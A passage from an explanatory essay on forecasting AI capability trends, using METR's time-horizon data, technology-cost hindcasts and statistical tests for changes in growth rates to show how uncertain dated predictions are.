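A handful of tasks can change the estimated time horizon just as much. Excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from four machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Task lengths are also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and about a fifth of researchers' estimates are off by more than a factor of four. Correcting for that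 noise might reduce the time horizon by 25–40%, although the analyst was very unsure of this.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Its next major update came in November, and Newsroom America reports that METR found some abilities still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

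The rest of the title is "and are getting harder to measure", and the open-ended tasks show one reason. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Grading these tasks takes judgement, whereas a program can grade most coding tasks. A doubling time measured mainly on work that a program can grade is therefore weak evidence of how fast models are improving at open-ended work.

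### From a rate to a date

To turn a standing rate into a dated target, one needs a starting level V₀ on a date t₀, a doubling time D and a target level V*. If growth continues at the same rate, the quantity reaches the target on the date T for which

V* = V₀ × 2^((T − t₀)/D).

Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for T gives

T = t₀ + D × log₂(V*/V₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, n. The forecaster multiplies n by the doubling time and adds the result to the starting date.

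The formula gives the size of both kinds of delay in the invented example, where the delay from a wrong rate grew with the distance of the target and the delay from a wrong starting level stayed the same. If D is wrong by ten days, the date is wrong by 10 × n days. If the true starting level is k times the measured one, the date is earlier by D × log₂ k, so an error of a factor of two shifts the date by one doubling time. Similarly, raising the target level from one month of work to two delays the date by one doubling time.

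Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, can serve as an example. Its time horizon is 320 minutes in METR's January revision. The target is one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. Reaching it would take log₂(10,020/320) = 4.97 doublings. METR's 95% interval for the starting level is 170 to 729 minutes, and the last column of the table shows the dates calculated from those two values.

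| Doubling time | Time to the target | Date reached | Range from the starting level alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 | December 2027 to January 2029 |
| 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 | April 2027 to January 2028 |
| 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 | October 2026 to April 2027 |

The choice of window alone moves the date by 17 months. The interval for the starting level spans 2.1 doublings, or about nine months at the middle estimate of the doubling time. The interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives dates from May 2027 to February 2028, which is also a spread of about nine months. For a target ten doublings away, the spread due to the doubling time would be twice as wide, but the spread due to the starting level would stay the same.

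These errors are correlated, because the latest model usually supplies the starting level and helps determine the slope. If METR overestimates that model's time horizon, the forecaster starts too high and projects too steep a slope, and both mistakes make the predicted date too early.

A forecaster can reduce this problem by starting from the fitted line instead of the latest record, but this choice can change the forecast date a great deal. In January 2026 one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), said that the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months would reach 167 hours in 2030. The table gives July 2028 for nearly the same rate. A line that doubles every seven months and reaches 167 hours at the start of 2030 is at only about 75 minutes in November 2025, less than a quarter of what METR measured for Opus 4.5. Most of the difference between the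 two dates therefore comes from the starting level. The forecaster has to decide whether the models of 2025 had moved permanently above the old line or would fall back towards it.

The rate and the starting level should also come from the same set of tasks, because the January 2026 revision showed that changing the tasks can shift a model's level by half.

### The projections and later measurements

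Opus 4.6 was the first chance to compare these projections with a new record. The model came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By then the three rates implied time horizons of about 7, 8 and 9.5 hours, from slowest to fastest. METR's estimate was higher, at about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was compatible with every rate in the table.

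Taking the Opus 4.6 estimate as the new starting level still changes the forecast. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, the trend would reach 167 hours in June 2027, almost three months earlier than if it started from Opus 4.5. Cotra had to choose between rates in January, when forecasting the record for the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real.

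The old suite then reached the limit of its range before it could show which rate was right. Starting from Opus 4.5, the projection reaches 16 hours in April 2026 at the fastest rate, in June at the middle rate and in October at the slowest. In May, METR warned about measurements above 16 hours. By early December 2026, the projections had spread to about 101, 39 and 20 hours. With an error of a factor of two, which METR regards as typical of its past estimates, one could still tell 20 hours from 101, but not from 39. Measurement in this range is possible only with the longer tasks in the November update.

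### Why the rate is more robust than the level

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), an independent reanalysis, tested how much METR's results are affected by uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. It carried that uncertainty through both stages of the calculation and included the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

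The logarithm explains why. If every human time is too long by the same factor c, every time horizon is too long by c as well, and

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h.

The whole line moves up by a constant, and its slope stays the same. The METR author who gave the 2030 date made a similar point about GPT-2. Its time horizon might be half a second or three seconds, but the difference hardly affects a trend that spans several orders of magnitude.

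An error leaves a growth rate unchanged only if it is the same at both ends of the series. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional, and METR would underestimate recent models more than old ones. If the times for the long tasks are half what they should be and those for the short tasks are right, the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is 7.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the average doubling time over those 32 months falls from 151 days to 131. Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so errors in their estimated lengths could also make growth look faster than it was.

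Forecasting a date requires a reliable estimate of the level as well as a robust rate. At a doubling time of 130.8 days, a 10% error in the rate moves the date for the 167-hour target by about two months, while an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level moves it by about five. The rate error has the larger effect only for targets more than 12 doublings away.

The level matters even more if the target concerns a different kind of work. METR found that time horizons on visual computer use, in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, although other domains showed similar exponential trends. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the doubling time were also 130.8 days, computer use would reach any given time horizon about two years after software did.

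### From a date back to a rate

The formula also works in reverse. Given a dated target and a starting level, the average doubling time needed to arrive exactly on time is

D = (T − t₀) / log₂(V*/V₀).

Suppose someone forecasts a time horizon of 167 hours by the end of 2027, starting from Opus 4.5. That leaves 767 days for 4.97 doublings, so the doubling time must average about 154 days or less. If the starting level is 170 minutes, the target requires a doubling every 130 days, but if it is 729 minutes, one every 203 days is enough. A forecaster who trusts the long-run rate of 196.5 days would therefore call the target likely or unlikely depending on where in METR's interval the true level lies.

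An average doesn't determine a path. The table shows three that all reach 167 hours by the end of 2027.

| Path from November 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 154 days throughout | 32 hours | 167 hours | about 860 hours |
| Doubles every 88.6 days, then stops at 167 hours | 124 hours | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| Doubles every 196.5 days until the end of 2026, then every 125 days | 22 hours | 167 hours | about 1,270 hours |

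At the end of 2026, the path that later stalls is far ahead, and the one that ends highest is last. Someone who knew only that the target had been met could not tell these paths apart, even though their values a year later differ more than sevenfold. A long pause followed by a single 31-fold jump in December 2027 would also meet the target.

A person who publishes only a date therefore commits only to a minimum average rate, and others can't recover the rate the forecaster had in mind. To make that rate testable before the deadline, the forecaster would have to publish the starting level and some intermediate values. In this example, a measurement at the end of 2026 could distinguish 124 hours from 32, but with METR's usual margin of error it could not distinguish 32 from 22.

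## How far a continuing trend can stray from its forecast

One forecast has the time horizon reaching one month in July 2028 and another in 2030, but both use nearly the same growth rate. They differ over what happens after a shock, which is a single period's departure from the average growth rate.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that accumulate

Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every year on average, but a bad first year leaves it at 150 instead of 200. If the shock fades, the series returns to its original trend line and reaches 400 in year 2 and 1,600 in year 4. If shocks accumulate, growth resumes from 150 at the same underlying rate, and the series reaches 300 in year 2 and 1,200 in year 4. It then misses a target of 1,600 by a quarter, and it will stay that far below the original line unless a later year is unusually good.

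Let y_t be the natural logarithm of the quantity in year t, and μ its average yearly change, or drift. When shocks fade, the model is

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t,

where the shock e_t affects year t alone. Statisticians call such a series trend-stationary. The alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each year builds on the one before:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Adding up the years from the start gives

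y_t = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_t).

When shocks last, the trend's value in any year is the original line plus every shock so far. If the yearly shocks are independent and each has a standard deviation of K, their sum after t years has a standard deviation of K√t. Even a forecaster who knows the rate exactly will typically be wrong by K after one year, 2K after four and 3K after nine. When shocks fade, the typical error is the same however many years ahead the forecast is.

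The average yearly change, however, has an error of only K√t/t = K/√t, which shrinks with time. A random walk can therefore move further from its forecast values even as its measured rate approaches the forecast rate, so a missed value does not necessarily show that the forecast rate was wrong.

In practice forecasters also have to estimate the rate, and a small error in it grows with distance. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that the variance of the forecast then grows with the square of the horizon in both models. But it grows from very different levels. For a rate estimated from T observations and a forecast h periods ahead, Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give these variances, as multiples of the variance of a single shock:

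- fading shocks: approximately 1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³
- accumulating shocks: h + h²/T

With 38 observations and a horizon of ten years, these come to 1.2 and 12.6.

Choosing the wrong model can make the stated uncertainty far too small or far too large. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 observations and compared the standard error that the usual formula reports for the growth rate with how much the estimates actually varied. The reported error was about 12 times too small when they fitted a straight line to a random walk, and about 10 times too large when they treated a series with fading shocks as a random walk.

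The formula given earlier for the error in METR's slope assumes that the points scatter independently around the line, so it understates the error if AI progress is a random walk. METR's data probably contain both temporary and lasting shocks. An error in measuring one model doesn't carry over to the next, because METR measures each model afresh, but a discovery that later models build on affects all the points that follow.

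The evidence from other fields favours accumulating shocks. *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data* (1996) compared the two models' forecasts of 14 annual US economic series, and the random walk did better for a range of sample sizes and horizons. For technology costs, the main evidence is *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which found that a random walk with drift forecasts better on average than a fitted line, especially at short horizons. A fitted line does poorly at short horizons because its forecasts don't start from the current value of the series. If the series is a random walk, Clements and Hendry's formulas imply that a line fitted to 37 observations has about six times the squared error of the correct model one year ahead, but only 1.6 times ten years ahead.

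### Predicting the size of the error

Farmer and Lafond wanted a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be, and to test it on many technologies at once. Their method has the following steps.

1. Take the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in each year, adjusted for inflation.
2. Calculate the last m yearly changes, which requires m + 1 years of data. Their average is the estimated drift, and their standard deviation is the estimated noise, K̂.
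3. Forecast the cost τ years ahead by starting from the latest value and adding τ times the drift.
4. Subtract the forecast from the logarithm of the actual cost, and divide the difference by K̂.

So m is the length of the estimation window, counted in yearly changes, and τ is the forecast horizon in years. The last step puts a steady technology and an erratic one on the same scale. If costs follow a random walk with independent, normally distributed shocks, the average of the squared result is

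(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, which would occur even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the window, and at longer horizons the error in the rate adds more variance than the shocks do.

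The fraction in front corrects for the noise also being an estimate. It is 2 for a window of five changes and 1.06 for a window of 37. For the same reason, the errors should follow Student's t distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

The drift in step 2 depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because the intermediate values cancel when the yearly changes are added up. An unusual cost at either end therefore distorts the estimated rate.

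So far the formula treats each year's shock as independent of the last. In many of the cost series, a year of fast progress tends to precede another one. This is positive autocorrelation, and Farmer and Lafond allowed for it by adding a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each yearly change:

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1).

When θ is positive, good and bad years come in runs and cancel each other less. For long windows and horizons, this multiplies the expected squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.5 when θ is 0.25 and 1.9 when θ is 0.63. At θ = −1, which gives the model with fading shocks, the multiplier is zero because each year's shock is undone in the next.

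The estimates of θ for single technologies are rough because most of the series are short. Eight are almost exactly 1 or −1, which usually indicates a failed estimate. Of the other 45, 35 are positive, and their average across all 45 is 0.27. Some of this positive autocorrelation may come from how the data were compiled, since many of the figures are yearly averages and averaging a random walk creates some autocorrelation by itself.

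### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts. For each technology, they treated a past year as the present, estimated the drift and noise from earlier years only, and forecast every later year on record. They then moved forward a year and repeated the procedure. They used a window of only five year-to-year changes so that they could also make forecasts for short series.

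Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose compilers collected whatever cost records they could find. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 series covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 in which costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From these series they could make 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

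There is less evidence here than these numbers suggest, because neighbouring forecasts share most of their data and long series contribute far more forecasts than short ones. The cost of milk in the United States, with 79 years of data, accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts and for a fifth of those made up to 20 years ahead. Only nine series are long enough for even one 20-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight did not qualitatively change the results. To allow for the overlap, they simulated artificial data sets with the same lengths, drifts and noise levels, made the same forecasts with them, and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

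The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but without autocorrelation the predicted squared errors were too small by a factor of about two. Setting θ to 0.25, a weighted average of the estimates for single technologies, still left them too small. Farmer and Lafond then found that a value of 0.63 best matched the size of the errors. With this value, the errors of all 53 technologies at all 20 horizons fitted the predicted Student distribution well. In 16–21% of the simulations, depending on the measure of fit, the simulated errors deviated from that distribution more than the real ones did. With θ = 0.25, this happened in about 1% of the simulations or less.

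This is a good result for such a simple model, but the value of θ, 0.63, came from the same errors that the model then fitted. Fitting one number could not have guaranteed a match at 20 horizons or the right shape of distribution. Still, 0.63 is more than twice the value estimated from the series themselves, and it may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as occasional changes in the drift. Farmer and Lafond did not model trend breaks, though any breaks in the data contributed to the errors they measured. They also thought the true θ probably differs between technologies.

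Longer windows of past data gave smaller forecast errors, up to 16 changes, the longest window tested in detail. The improvement was about as large as it would have been if the rates had stayed constant. A forecaster of these cost series would therefore have done best to use as much history as possible, although this doesn't rule out a break in any one series.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up study, *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*, using Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production instead of time. They tested it on 51 products and technologies and found that their predicted error distribution worked reasonably well. In the vast majority of cases, forecasts from Wright's law and from the time-based method missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

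### The technologies that did not improve

The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, American corn, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year on average. Leaving these out makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but the hindcasts then rely on information that a forecaster at the time did not have. The significance test used each series' whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. A technology whose cost fell for 15 years and then rose for 15 would probably fail the test, and removing it would take some of the worst forecasts out of the sample.

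The hindcasts therefore show how far costs stray from forecasts for technologies that kept improving over the record as a whole. They are weaker evidence about a technology that has improved so far but may not continue to. Selecting technologies that improved should make forecasts of progress look better than they were, yet even in this sample, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted at long horizons. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

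Farmer and Lafond also repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time removing a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew in the same way. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few series, but this check can't detect the selection bias, because every random half consists of technologies that improved. A stricter hindcast would repeat the significance test at each starting year, using only the data available by then.

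It is hard to judge how much the selection matters. Several of the 13 are commodities such as oil and corn, which few people would have expected to get steadily cheaper. But the database was also assembled from published records, and people are probably more likely to collect and publish cost data on technologies that succeed.

### Transistor costs ten years ahead

The cost of a transistor is one of the fastest-falling series in the data. Over 38 years, its natural logarithm had a drift of −0.50 a year and a noise of 0.24. That drift means the cost falls by 39% a year and halves about every 17 months. Over ten years the logarithm should fall by 5, which makes transistors about 148 times cheaper.

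The 38 years of data give 37 yearly changes, so m = 37 and τ = 10. The expected squared error is

36/34 × (10 + 100/37) = 13.4.

The square root of the bracket is 3.67, and multiplying by the noise of 0.24 gives a standard deviation of 0.88 in the logarithm. This corresponds to a factor of e^0.88, or about 2.4, in cost. Since the logarithm falls by 0.50 a year, the same deviation shifts the date at which the trend reaches a given cost by 0.88/0.50, or about 1.8 years. Most of the variance comes from future shocks, which contribute 10 to the bracket, while error in the estimated rate contributes 2.7.

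| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | One standard deviation in cost | One standard deviation in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | a factor of 1.3 | 0.5 years |
| 5 | 12-fold | a factor of 1.8 | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 148-fold | a factor of 2.4 | 1.8 years |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | a factor of 3.9 | 2.7 years |

A 95% interval at ten years extends by a factor of 5.7 on either side of the forecast, so transistors could become anywhere from 26 to 840 times cheaper without giving much reason to doubt the rate. Moore's 1965 forecast, which was for the number of components on a chip rather than their cost, was off by a factor of two after ten years. A miss of that size would be unremarkable for a series as variable as transistor cost.

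These figures assume independent shocks. With θ = 0.63, the value that matched the hindcasts, one standard deviation at ten years rises to a factor of 3.3 in cost and 2.4 years in date. With θ = 0.19, the value estimated from the transistor series, it is a factor of 2.8 in cost and 2.0 years in date.

If shocks faded instead, the forecast would look far more precise. Each yearly change would contain this year's shock minus last year's, so a noise of 0.24 in the changes would correspond to shocks of only 0.17. The ten-year error would be a factor of 1.2 in cost, or four to five months in date. Two analysts with the same data and estimated rate could therefore disagree about whether a twofold miss is routine or nearly impossible.

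A shorter window of past data also makes the forecast much less certain. If the forecaster had only five yearly changes to work from, with the same drift and noise, one standard deviation at ten years would be a factor of 6.4 in cost.

Transistors are also unusually steady for a technology that improves so fast. Across the 53 series, faster progress generally comes with more noise. The line Farmer and Lafond fitted to this relationship gives a noise of 0.40 for a drift of −0.50, which would make the ten-year error a factor of 4.3 instead of 2.4. Anyone who judges other fast-improving technologies by the history of computer chips will therefore expect their trends to be more reliable than they are.

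A forecast of a slow trend can have a small error in value but a large one in date, because a slow-moving series takes a long time to make up even a small shortfall. The price of solar panels had a drift of −0.10 and a noise of 0.15 over 34 years. Ten years ahead, one standard deviation is a factor of 1.7 in price and 5.6 years in date. Using θ = 0.63, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, even though their model assumes that the downward trend continues.

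### When a series first crosses a threshold

"Transistors will be 148 times cheaper in ten years' time" is a claim about the cost on one date, while "Transistors will become 148 times cheaper within ten years" is a claim about when the cost first reaches a threshold. If the cost follows a random walk, it can fall below the threshold and rise back above it by the end of the ten years, making the second claim true and the first false. A dated target is a claim of the second kind, so its chance of success depends on when the cost first crosses the threshold.

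For a random walk with drift in continuous time, this time follows the inverse Gaussian distribution. *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), a cosmology paper that uses the distribution, traces the result to a 1915 article by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. The name is misleading, since nobody obtains it by inverting a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The normal distribution describes where the random walk is at a fixed time, and the inverse Gaussian describes when it first reaches a fixed level. If d is the distance to the threshold in logarithms, s the speed of the drift towards it and K the noise, then

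mean = d/s, variance = dK²/s³.

The mean is the date the conversion formula gives for a trend without noise. Halving the speed doubles the expected wait but makes the variance eight times as large, because the variance is inversely proportional to the cube of the speed.

For transistors, d = 5, s = 0.50 and K = 0.24. The mean crossing time is 5/0.50 = 10 years, and the variance is 5 × 0.0576/0.125 = 2.3, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5 years. This is less than the 1.8 years calculated above because the formula treats the drift as known exactly, and uncertainty about the drift also widens the distribution of crossing times.

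The distribution is also lopsided. The first crossing has a 95% chance of coming between 7.4 and 13.3 years after the start, which is between 2.6 years early and 3.3 years late. A series that falls behind has more time for further shocks to delay it. Most crossings therefore come slightly before the mean. Transistor costs have a 53% chance of reaching the threshold at some point in the ten years and a 50% chance of being below it on the last day.

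The gap is wider for a slower and noisier series. On their past trend, solar panels should become 2.7 times cheaper in ten years. The chance that the price is below that level at the end of the ten years is again 50%, but the chance that it has been below that level at least once by then is 59%. Two forecasters who agree about the trend can therefore give different probabilities if one reads the question as "on" a date and the other as "by" it. The difference is smaller with yearly data, which don't show crossings that reverse within the year.

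The distinction disappears in a frontier series such as METR's. The series tracks a record, which never falls, so it is above a threshold on a given date exactly when some model has crossed that threshold by then. But an ordinary random walk can fall, so neither the inverse Gaussian formula nor the error formula for costs applies to a frontier series without adjustment.

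## Testing whether the rate has changed

Because shocks accumulate, a quantity can end up far from its forecast value even though its underlying growth rate has not changed. To test the rate, an analyst has to compare growth in one period with growth in another and judge whether the difference is larger than the usual scatter would produce. An increase counts against the stated rate as much as a decrease does, so a claim that a quantity will keep doubling every year is wrong if the quantity starts doubling every six months.

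### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It applies when the analyst suspects a trend break on a particular date. The analyst fits one straight line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better by more than chance would allow. Let S be the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ the sums around the two separate lines, n the number of observations and k the number of parameters in each line (two, a level and a slope). The statistic is

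F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)].

The numerator is the improvement per extra parameter, and the denominator is the scatter that remains.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines results from many AI benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, lists nine models that set a record between March 2025 and March 2026, from Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 points to GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6. Suppose a forecaster suspects that the rate changed at the end of October 2025.

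| Models | Slope, points per year | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 13.4 | 7.13 |
| Five released by October 2025 | 10.0 | 2.97 |
| Four released from November 2025 | 16.3 | 1.17 |

The two separate lines leave 4.14 in total, so

F = [(7.13 − 4.14)/2] / [4.14/5] = 1.8.

With this many observations and parameters, F must exceed 5.79 to be significant at the 5% level. A value of 1.8 or more would occur about a quarter of the time if nothing had changed. The slope rose by more than 60%, but nine points are too few to rule out chance.

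Chow's test assumes that the errors around the lines are independent. If shocks accumulate, the series drifts away from any fitted line for years at a time, and the test finds breaks that aren't there. For such a series, it is safer to compare the average yearly change before and after the date, since the yearly changes are roughly independent.

### Searching for the date

Analysts usually don't know the date of a break in advance. They see a bend in the chart and test for a break there, or they try every possible date and report the one with the highest F. In the ECI example, four dates leave at least three models on each side, and they give F values of 0.5, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.6. The highest is for a break after GPT-5, in August 2025, and is far below the ordinary threshold of 5.79. In a longer series, though, the highest F among many dates will often pass the ordinary threshold by chance.

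Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how much stricter the threshold has to be. For a test of a single average in a large sample, F must exceed 3.84 if the date of the break is known. If the break could lie anywhere in the middle 70% of the data, F must exceed almost 9, so the two averages must differ by about three standard errors instead of two. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the test to several breaks in 1998. Their method finds the set of dates that leaves the smallest total error. After finding one break, an analyst can test for another, though the threshold rises with each break already found, and a dozen data points can hardly support more than one.

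A date that comes from outside the series avoids this penalty. The release of the first reasoning model, for example, is a reason to suspect a break in AI progress at that point. But the analyst must have chosen the date without looking at the chart, and people more often notice a bend first and then look for an event near it.

### Running checks and repeated looks

A simple way to check a standing rate as new data arrive is to keep a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954 for monitoring factory output, and Brown, Durbin and Evans adapted it to fitted lines in 1975. Each year the analyst subtracts the claimed growth from the actual growth, divides by the normal yearly noise and adds the result to a running total. The errors tend to cancel if the claimed rate is right, but if it is wrong they mostly have the same sign and the total drifts away from zero.

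In the earlier example, a quantity supposedly doubles every year, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, but actually grows by a steady 50%, or 0.58 doublings. Each year adds −0.83 to the total. If the claim were true, the total after t years would have a standard deviation of √t, so a single test at the 5% level has limits of ±1.96√t. The total passes the lower limit in year 6, when it is −4.98 and the limit is −4.80.

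That is only valid for someone who decided beforehand to test once, in year 6. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent tests is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

An analyst who tests ten unrelated series at the 5% level and reports any that shows a break has about a 40% chance of a false alarm if no rate has changed. Repeated tests of a single growing series are not independent, because each includes the data from the last, so the chance is lower. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that it is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests. It keeps rising with further tests, and someone who retests a true standing rate at the 5% level forever will eventually reject it.

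The remedy is to set wider limits. Brown, Durbin and Evans's limits keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5% over a record of fixed length. For 20 years they are roughly ±(4.24 + 0.42t), and the total in the example crosses them in year 11. But a standing rate has no final year. For records with no fixed end, Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proposed limits in 1996 that widen fast enough to keep the chance of a false alarm low, however long the record runs. Their method estimates the normal rate and noise from an initial period, during which the rate must not have changed.

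Anytime-valid tests offer the same protection, and the analyst can stop or continue at any point for any reason. The idea is to bet against the claim at odds that would be fair if it were true. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who starts with one unit and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units in a fair game. An analyst can therefore reject the claim at the 5% level once the bets have multiplied the stake by 20. For normally distributed errors and a running total of S after t years, one such betting strategy, which goes back to Herbert Robbins, has a value of

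M = exp(S² / (2(t + 1))) / √(t + 1).

In the example, M is only 2.2 in year 6, when the single test already rejects the claim. It reaches 17 in year 13 and passes 20 in year 14. Testing every year with no end date therefore takes eight years longer to reject the claim than a single test at the right moment.

### How little a dozen points can rule out

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a change that really happened. Transistor costs, whose logarithm fell by 0.50 a year with a noise of 0.24, are among the steadiest of the fast-improving series. Suppose an analyst has 12 yearly changes, six before a known date and six after it, and that the rate halved on that date. The annual fall in cost would have dropped from 39% to 22%. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

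0.24 × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 0.14,

and the test has only about a 37% chance of detecting the change. For an 80% chance, the rate would have to drop almost to zero, from 0.50 to about 0.07. Alternatively, the analyst could wait for about 31 years of data, half of them on each side of the break. If the analyst also has to search for the date, the chances are worse.

When the record is short, "no break detected" is therefore weak support for a standing rate. Publishing an interval for the size of the change helps. If the two averages in this example were equal, the 95% interval would still run from −0.31 to +0.31, so the true rate after the break could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.81 a year.

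METR's first report on time horizons, in March 2025, said that progress might have sped up in 2024. Only six models supported the idea, and METR kept a doubling time of seven months as its main figure. Later models supported the faster rate. Six models were too few to establish that rate, but this did not show that the old one still held.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration by comparing forecasts instead of calculating an F statistic. It used four measures of AI ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch AI built the last two with item response theory, a method from educational testing. For the mathematics index, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

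p = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This puts models on a common scale even if they took different tests.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Global linear | one constant rate |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
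| Piecewise linear | one line, or two with a break if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented linear | a rate that rises slowly, with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | a rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | growth proportional to a power of time greater than one |
| Exponential | a rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | growth that becomes infinite on a finite date |

On a logarithmic measure such as METR's, the "linear" curve already means exponential growth in the time horizon.

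To compare the curves, Epoch AI used expanding-window validation, a form of hindcast. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, using at least four or five points, and forecast everything that came later. Then it added one observation and repeated the process. The first windows ended between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the measure. Epoch AI calculated the errors for the next point and for horizons of three, six, nine and twelve months. It had chosen the six-month horizon beforehand as the main one. As with break dates, choosing beforehand matters because someone could otherwise pick whichever combination of the five horizons and eight curves suits them.

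On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, curves that allow acceleration did clearly better than a single straight line. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models did best across the three. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, started at a higher level than the earlier trend implied, and their line was about two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single line forecast best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

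The results held across four versions of the data. One used only record-setting models, another used the main numbered releases of three companies, and two converted the records to daily values. The daily values guard against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress at the frontier. Epoch AI also tested the ranking of the curves by dropping observations, and the order near the top often changed. Several accelerating curves forecast about equally well on any single measure, so Epoch AI did not give a precise new rate. The study does not establish whether growth has moved to a new constant rate or is still speeding up, and the difference has a large effect on any predicted date a few years away.

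The three positive results are also not fully independent. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, a setup that companies have not focused on in training. Epoch AI suggests this may explain why the test found no break in WeirdML's trend. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to find a break, and its result is weak evidence that progress on such tasks stayed at the old rate.

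The split does not establish that reasoning itself caused the acceleration, because companies also expanded reinforcement learning (training on rewards for correct answers) and let models use more computing power per answer over the same few months. Nguyen and Fithian also found that task difficulty is uneven in METR's task set. This unevenness can change the slope of METR's series even if the pace of progress stays the same, although it would not explain the change in the mathematics index.

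### A jump or a change of slope

A jump raises the level of a series once without changing its rate, while a change in slope keeps widening the gap between the series and the old trend. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. After a jump of five points, it reaches every later target four months sooner. If the slope doubles instead, the index is a year ahead of the old trend after one year and two years ahead after two.

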